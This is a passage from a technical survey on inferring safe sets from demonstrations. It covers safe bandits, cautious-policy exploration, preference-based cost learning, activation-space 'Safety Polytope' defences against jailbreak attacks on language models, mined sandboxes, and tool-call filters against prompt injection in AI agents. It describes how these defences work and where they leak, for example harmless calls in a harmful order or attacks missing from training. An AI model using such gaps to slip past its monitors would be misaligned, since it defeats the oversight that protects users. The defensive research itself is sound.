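A linear constraint lets the learner extrapolate further than the smoothness rule does. Suppose an action of size $x$ has risk $\theta x$, the limit is 1, and the learner knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 5. Actions up to 0.2 are then safe. The learner tries 0.2 and measures a risk of 0.4, accurate to within 0.1. So $\theta$ is at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and actions up to 1/2.5 = 0.4 are safe. The smoothness rule with $L=5$ would have certified only actions up to 0.3.

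*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) analyses this strategy for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. The learner first takes random actions from a small region that is safe for every possible parameter. It then keeps a confidence set of parameters and permits only the actions that are safe under all of them, as a set-membership learner would. It never observes the constraint directly, but the losses it observes depend on the same unknown parameters.

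How much this caution adds to the loss depends on where the best safe action is. If it is strictly inside the limit, by a margin the learner knows, the total loss compared with always taking that action grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. If it is exactly on the limit, the proven bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss after a million rounds is then 0.01 per round instead of 0.001. The second case is probably common, since a constraint that matters usually rules out actions that would otherwise be better.

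Another way to explore is to blend a known safe action with an untested one. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) uses this method to expand the safe set step by step. If the safe action has a risk of 0.5 and the untested action has a risk of at most 3, a blend with 20% of the untested action has a risk of at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, which is within the limit.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) scales each proposed action back towards a known safe action and never breaks a constraint. If no safe action is known, the bound on total violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds allow ten times the violation. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to sequential problems with linear structure, where the learner must be safe in every episode.

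Linear extrapolation is dangerous when the true relationship curves upwards. For example, a car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed. A learner that measures the distance at 20 km/h and assumes it is proportional to speed will expect it to be three times as long at 60 km/h, when it is about nine times as long.

### Starting from a cautious policy

The known safe start can be a whole policy, learned from recordings or in an imperfect simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds on such a cautious policy in a method called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It takes the action if the total is below the budget and otherwise follows the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10. If the cost so far is 6 and the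 estimate is 3, the total is 9 and SOOPER takes the action. If the cost so far later reaches 7.5 and the estimate is 2.8, the total is 10.3 and the cautious policy takes over.

SOOPER tries risky behaviour only in a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. The learner therefore does better if it finds a rewarding route on which the cautious policy never has to take over.

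At first, the best policy may look unsafe under some plausible model of the world. To rule such models out, the learner may need data from states where it expects little reward. SOOPER gives it a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget and the average shortfall in reward tends to zero. They assume known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, accurate error bounds for the model, and a starting policy that is safe under every initially plausible model.

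On five simulated tasks with changed dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. It also stayed within the budget when it started from a policy trained on two million recorded steps. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained policy and stayed within the budget during learning in all five runs. These costs are averages, usually over 128 trajectories in simulation, so individual trajectories may still have exceeded the budget.

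SOOPER learns the environment's dynamics but does not need to learn the constraints, because it observes the costs and knows the budget. A learner with only demonstrations could use the hull's facets as costs and a mixture of demonstrators as the cautious policy. It would then learn to perform better inside the hull but would not enlarge the hull.

### Asking a person

The learner can enlarge the feasible set by asking whether an action is allowed, without anyone having to take it. In the earlier speed-cap example, the learner was unsure about speeds between 19 and 30 m/s. It can ask whether 24.5 m/s, the midpoint, is allowed, and either answer halves the uncertain range. Seven questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to less than 0.1 m/s. Questions about speeds outside the uncertain range would add no information.

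The learner can also ask for a new demonstration. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) do this by choosing the demonstrator's start and goal. Their algorithm draws plausible constraints from a Gaussian process and finds the point on each one's boundary where the estimate is most uncertain. It then places the start and goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary there. Like the KKT methods, this one assumes that the demonstrator's path is locally optimal, and it needs no constraint violations.

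For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the algorithm classified 99.2% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.2% when it chose starts and goals at random. The errors include unsafe points classified as safe, so the learned set is not conservative. The demonstrations the algorithm requests can also be unsafe. In most of the experiments, it required an estimated probability of only 30% or 55% that a proposed start or goal was safe, so a human demonstrator would have to be free to refuse.

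People may find it easier to compare two recordings than to provide new ones. The usual model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person judges trajectory $\tau_1$ to be safer than $\tau_2$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned cost. Comparisons alone can't locate the limit, because adding the same number to every cost changes none of them. People therefore also label each trajectory as safe or unsafe, which puts the limit at $\hat C=0$.

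Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the learned costs can still be badly wrong on average. Suppose nine trips in ten cost 1, the tenth costs 100, and the average must be at most 5. The true average is 10.9. A model that gives the good trips a cost of −1 and the bad one a cost of 3 ranks and labels every trip correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the driver appears safe.

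PbCRL trains the model to place unsafe trajectories well above zero. It adjusts the size of this gap until the model labels the right share of trajectories as unsafe. This does not necessarily correct the average. In the example, the model already labels the right share as unsafe, one in ten, so the adjustment would leave the error in place.

In practice the change helped. The table shows average return followed by average true cost for the final policies on three simulated navigation tasks.

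| Task (cost limit) | True costs known | PbCRL | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

The standard model exceeded the limits by 20% to 35%, while PbCRL stayed within them. On a simulated walking task, however, the standard model also met the limit and earned a higher return than PbCRL. Li and colleagues prove that their method converges but not that it is safe while learning, and they assume that people's answers contain no errors. The method also needs unsafe trajectories for people to label, preferably produced in a simulator.

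A written rule can specify a constraint without unsafe examples. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies recordings with no unsafe behaviour and adds a description of the constraint in ordinary language. The learner then depends on the description being complete and on its own interpretation of it.

### Discovering constraints along the way

Sometimes the guaranteed safe set is so small, or so broken up, that the learner can't reach its goal inside it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) let the robot enter uncertain regions when this happens. They compute the constraints consistent with the demonstrations and, in their experiments, treat them all as equally likely. The robot plans a path that balances path cost against the probability of violating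 a constraint. It then updates the probabilities with what its sensors detect and replans.

One test used a simulated quadrotor with an unknown payload and an obstacle of uncertain size. The quadrotor could detect a violation only by hitting something or exceeding its control limit. Starting from one demonstration, it averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that tried to satisfy a random sample of possible constraints averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only the provably unsafe region averaged 9.10.

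In a maze, the quadrotor used a laser sensor to detect obstacles up to two metres away. Chou and colleagues also kept it out of states from which it could no longer avoid a collision, so it could explore uncertain areas without hitting anything. Its average control cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed in the guaranteed safe set and 5.51 for one that explored optimistically. The laser made exploration much safer than the bump sensor did because it revealed constraints before the robot broke them rather than after.

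The robot also has to detect when its assumptions about the form of the constraints are wrong. A simulated arm that had assumed a single box-shaped obstacle bumped into a second one, added another box to its model and found a way round. A collision at low speed is an acceptable way to learn this, but violating many other constraints would have worse consequences.

### Whether to expand at all

The case for never expanding the feasible set is that safe demonstrations can't test the assumptions expansion relies on. If a learner assumes the wrong Lipschitz constant, the error may become apparent only when it crosses the safety boundary. Its stated chance of failure, perhaps 1%, accounts for noisy measurements but not for false assumptions. Expansion also adds risk for little gain if the demonstrations already include a nearly optimal policy.

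The main argument against keeping the feasible set fixed is that it leaves the risk of trying new things with the demonstrators. If warehouse operators want their robots to move faster, someone has to drive one faster first, and that person may have no measured safety margin or certified way to return to a safe state. A fixed set can also become useless if conditions change and it no longer contains any policy the learner can carry out.

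The losses from refusing expansions also add up. Suppose an expansion saves one minute per trip, and a violation would do as much harm as losing 100,000 minutes. With a 1% chance of a violation, the expected harm is 1,000 minutes, which the expansion would save over 1,000 trips. A thousand cars that share what one of them learns would save that much in one trip each. This calculation assumes that saved time can compensate for the harm, which few people would accept if the violation might kill someone.

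Expanding the set is easiest to justify when the learner can measure its margin before reaching the limit and can retreat if the margin shrinks faster than expected. Some limits can't be detected until the learner crosses them. An allergic patient, for instance, may show no reaction to a drug until a dose causes a dangerous one. In such cases the learner should stay within its current set and ask someone who knows more.

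## Inferred safe sets for language models and software agents

A language model is a policy in the sense used above. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and a harmful answer is a trajectory that breaks a constraint. Choosing the features is the hard part. Speed and distance capture much of what makes driving safe, but nobody has a similar list of measurements for text.

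*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead takes the features from inside the model. Like CoCoRL, which Chen and Krause had also worked on, its Safety Polytope method uses a safe region with flat sides, but it lacks CoCoRL's guarantee that every policy in the hull is safe.

### The Safety Polytope

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called an activation. There is some evidence that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so a limit on a harmful concept might be a flat boundary. The method reads the activation at one layer, which has 4,096 numbers in the two larger models tested and 1,536 in the smallest. A small network, the concept encoder, converts it into 16,384 features $z$. A penalty keeps most of these near zero, so that each tends to represent a single concept. The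 safe region consists of the activations that satisfy $K$ constraints, called facets, of the form $\phi_k^{\top}z\le\xi_k$.

Chen and colleagues could not use Quickhull in so many dimensions, and an exact convex hull would have been too small to be useful anyway. If the safe activations filled a ball in 4,096 dimensions, the hull of $N$ examples would cover at most $N/2^{4096}$ of its volume, so the model would refuse almost all new inputs.

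They therefore train a classifier on examples that people or automatic tests have labelled safe or unsafe. It learns the facets and the encoder by minimising

$$\sum_{i\,\text{safe}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+\phi_k^{\top}z_i-\xi_k\big]_+\;+\sum_{i\,\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\phi_{k(i)}^{\top}z_i+\xi_{k(i)}\big]_+\;+\;\lambda_z\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert_1^2+\lambda_\phi\lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. The first term penalises any safe example that does not satisfy every constraint by a margin of at least $\kappa$. An unsafe example only has to break one constraint, $k(i)$, by the same margin. This is usually the one it breaks most, though the algorithm reassigns some examples at random so that a few facets don't do all the work. The last two terms keep the features sparse and the weights small.

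When the model writes an answer, the method checks the activation before each new token. If the activation is outside the polytope, the method looks for the nearest one inside,

$$\min_{h}\ \lVert h-h_{\text{original}}\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_k^{\top}z(h)\le\xi_k\ \text{ for all } k,$$

and the model continues from there. This is a safety filter that acts on activations. In the experiments, the filter took 100 gradient steps on a version of the problem that only penalises violations, so the new activation could still be outside.

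### What is lost

A case with one feature shows how this differs from a hull. Suppose the safe examples run from 0 to 1, the unsafe ones start at 3, and $\kappa=1$. With a single facet $z\le\xi$, the loss without its last two terms is zero only at $\xi=2$, while a hull of the safe examples would stop at 1. The classifier puts its boundary in the gap between the two groups, so if the real limit is 1.5, it permits the unsafe values between 1.5 and 2.

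The unsafe examples are also essential. Without them, a threshold of a million would give the same loss as a threshold of 2, because nothing in the formula would then penalise permitting too much. A set-membership learner refuses when it lacks the same evidence.

Even with a true hull, the earlier proof would not apply. It concerns a policy's expected totals, whereas an activation comes from a single token, and the average of two safe activations need not be safe. The labels are also rough, because in the main experiments every token got the label of the whole answer, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer counted as unsafe.

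Chen and colleagues do give a bound on the number of examples needed. For an error rate of $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{K\log K}{m^2}\log^2\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the width of the gap between safe and unsafe examples. The number of dimensions does not appear, which is encouraging. But the bound assumes that a polytope can separate the two groups perfectly, and the trained ones classified only 84% to 91% of test examples correctly. It also counts both kinds of error together, so a classifier with a 1% error rate could make all its mistakes by permitting harm.

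### Results on small models

The main experiments used three small models and nine types of attack, meaning prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. The polytope was learned from three of the types and tested on all nine. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the last column, the model refuses whenever the activation leaves the polytope, instead of having the activation moved back.

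| Model | Attack success, before → after | MMLU, before → after | MMLU if the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% → 0.26% | 45.8% → 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% → 3.25% | 63.4% → 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% → 11.81% | 52.7% → 52.7% | 51.2% |

These are large reductions, but the Qwen2 average includes one type of attack that succeeded every time, both with and without the defence. That type was not among the three used for training. The average success rate of the other eight fell from 18.5% to 0.8%.

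The last column shows how much harmless text the polytope rejects. Ministral scored 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the polytope must have rejected a large share of ordinary exam questions. These false alarms did little harm because moving the activation back hardly changed the answers. A conservative learner that stops at every alarm would have left all the rejected questions unanswered.

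Ministral's answers became incoherent under many of the attacks, but stayed coherent in ordinary conversations. An incoherent answer probably counts as a failed attack, so some of the improvement may come from this incoherence.

The shape of the boundary seems to matter for this kind of correction. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified more test examples correctly on all three models. But when Chen and colleagues used that network to correct activations, attacks still succeeded about 5% of the time on Llama2 and 41% on Ministral.

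Uehara, Imai and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* that a polytope may need far fewer facets than the original's 20 to 30 or so. They trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features. On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets worked best in 12 of the 14 categories, one category needed three, and the last had no results. Accuracy was about 95% to 99%.

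These tests used examples from the same dataset as the training data and no attacks, so they measure how well the facets sort familiar text. In a test on the older Qwen2-1.5B with 482 prompts, the polytope raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. A separate safety model that checked the finished answers blocked 83.0% of harmful requests and allowed 95.5% of helpful ones. That looks like a better trade-off, but each check took about 59 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 for the polytope.

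Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing the flat facets with cones that enclose the unsafe examples. With one model for all categories, this raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.6%. However, the resulting safe set is not conservative, because it includes everything outside the cones, even activations unlike any in the training data.

The largest model in either study has about 20 billion parameters, and Uehara and colleagues used it only to compare layers. Neither study shows whether the approach would protect the much more capable models of late 2026.

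### Permissions mined from test runs

A safe set is easier to infer for what software does than for what it writes, because a program has a limited number of ways to affect anything outside itself. *Mining Sandboxes* (Jamrozik, von Styp-Rekowsky and Zeller, 2016) uses this to restrict phone apps. An automatic tester presses an app's buttons and records every sensitive call, meaning a request to the phone for something like the camera, location or contacts. The sandbox then blocks any sensitive call that did not occur in testing, or asks the user about it.

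This is a set-membership method that assumes nothing about the form of the constraint, so it permits only behavior observed during testing. That is enough here because there are few kinds of call to observe. Jamrozik (2018), in a doctoral thesis also called *Mining Sandboxes*, monitored 97 kinds of call. The first ten minutes of testing the messaging app Snapchat found 11 of them, and the rest of a much longer test found no new ones.

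Jamrozik then checked 13 apps against 18 hand-written examples of normal use. The sandbox raised two false alarms. One was in the eBay app, where the tester had no account and so never reached the pages behind the login.

The permissions were still rather broad. Because Snapchat reads the user's contacts to find friends, the sandbox would let any part of the app read them at any time, even in the background. A finer version records which button led to each call during testing, and permits contact access only after the user presses that button. It raised eight false alarms, compared with two for the coarser version, and testing took longer to cover the app's behaviour. Adding features to a hull involves the same trade-off.

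Server software gives similar results. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) used testing to reduce the number of system calls (requests to the operating system) permitted for eight software packages from a default of more than 300 to between 66 and 105 per package. The packages' core functions raised no false alarms.

A mined sandbox protects against changes in behaviour, but the original behaviour may not have been safe. If the app secretly uploads the user's contacts during testing, the sandbox will permit those uploads afterwards. More thorough testing therefore reduces false alarms but can also allow more harmful behaviour, so somebody still has to check that the test runs were safe.

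Harm can also occur without any new kind of call. Handrick, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up*, studied apps that someone had modified and republished, often with malicious code. They flagged a modified app if it made a sensitive call that the original had not made in testing. On 102 pairs from an earlier study, this rule caught 90% of the malicious versions. On 4,076 pairs, it caught only 40% and wrongly flagged 220 of the 1,181 harmless modified apps.

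One family of adware accounted for 1,170 of the 1,720 misses. Handrick and colleagues analyzed 30 of its samples and found that 29 had changed the same piece of code, apparently to make the app download a different file. This change required no sensitive calls beyond those the original app already made, so a mined sandbox would not have blocked it, even with longer testing.

### Tool calls by AI agents

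An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read files, send emails or make payments. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If the agent's normal behaviour is regular enough, a learner can infer which calls to expect and block the rest.

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, record where the agent got each value it passes to a tool. An account number might come from the user's request, or from an email that anyone could have written. Their system then checks each action in up to three stages:

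1. A classifier looks at the earlier calls and the sources of the values, and allows the action, blocks it or passes it on.
2. A list of values from earlier harmless runs, such as known recipients and accounts, settles some of the remaining cases.
3. A language model compares what is left with the user's request.

The second stage learns only from harmless runs, but the first also needs runs in which an attack succeeded, so it has the same weakness as the Safety Polytope. Sequeira and Iqbal tested two versions of it on 5,380 recorded runs.

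| First stage | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs refused | Decisions left to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Rules found by searching labelled runs | 95.3% | 10.7% | 31.0% |

On two existing benchmarks, the system blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and refused 4.9% of harmless runs. Refusals were more common, at 6% to 8%, for agents that shop or work with code, because these agents often have good reason to use values from pages that strangers wrote.

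The rule-based version allows any action that no rule covers. This keeps the agent useful in new situations, but a conservative learner would block such actions by default. All these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't measure what an attacker who knew about the defence could do.

Other systems also depend on examples of harm. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines an agent's safety rules using runs labelled safe or unsafe. If an attacker can add runs to the record, the learner may treat an attack as normal, as can happen with planted demonstrations.

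Needless refusals become more serious as tasks get longer. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of necessary calls, and each block ends the task, an agent will finish 82% of tasks that need 20 calls but only 13% of tasks that need 200. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate permission systems, and argues for measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a score that covers both kinds of error. At fixed points in a task, it presents a defence with possible next calls and checks whether the defence allows the calls the task needs and blocks the others.

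A record of safe runs shows which permissions an agent used, but the agent may not have needed all of them. *Aletheia* (2026) therefore removes a coding agent's permissions one at a time and checks whether it can still complete the task. A learner could use this test to shrink its inferred safe set without losing permissions that the tested tasks require.

### Harmless steps in a harmful order

A list of permitted calls can allow an unsafe run even if every call on it is harmless in the recorded runs. Suppose an office agent has two safe runs on record. In the first, it reads customer records and saves a summary to a file. In the second, it saves a draft to a file and publishes it. A third run could read the customer records, save a summary and publish it. This run would use only permitted calls, but it would expose the customers' data.

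Checking pairs of consecutive calls does not help, because the first run included reading and then saving, and the second included saving and then publishing. If the learner permitted only complete sequences it had seen, the agent could do little more than repeat old tasks. With ten tools there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and a thousand recorded runs would cover at most 1% of them.

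This is the same mistake as judging whether a car is safe from its position but not its speed. Whether publishing is safe depends on what the agent has already read, so the state has to include that. If the learner also records whether the agent has seen confidential data, then in the two safe runs the agent publishes only when it has not seen any. The third run requires publishing after seeing confidential data, which nobody has demonstrated, so the learner rejects it.

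| What the learner records | Does it permit the harmful run? |
|---|---|
| Single calls | Yes |
| Pairs of consecutive calls | Yes |
| Complete sequences | No, but it also refuses almost every new task |
| Each call, and whether the agent has read confidential data | No |

Someone has to know that confidentiality matters, just as someone had to include schools among the driving features. Each additional yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of combinations that the safe runs must cover. Twenty tools and five such facts give 640 combinations, and the agent will wrongly refuse every harmless one that is missing from the record.

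Repeating a permitted step can also do harm. If an agent sent at most three emails in every safe run, a list of permitted calls would still let it send a thousand. A hull handles this better because its features are totals over a whole run. If the number of emails were a feature, the learner would keep the average per run at three or below. Applying the limit to each run instead of the average would rule out a fourth email.

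A running total or a record of what the agent has read doesn't help if it resets between tasks. One run could save the customer summary to a file, and a later run could publish that file without having read any customer records. To prevent this, the system has to store the confidentiality label with the file, so that any agent that opens it later inherits the restriction.
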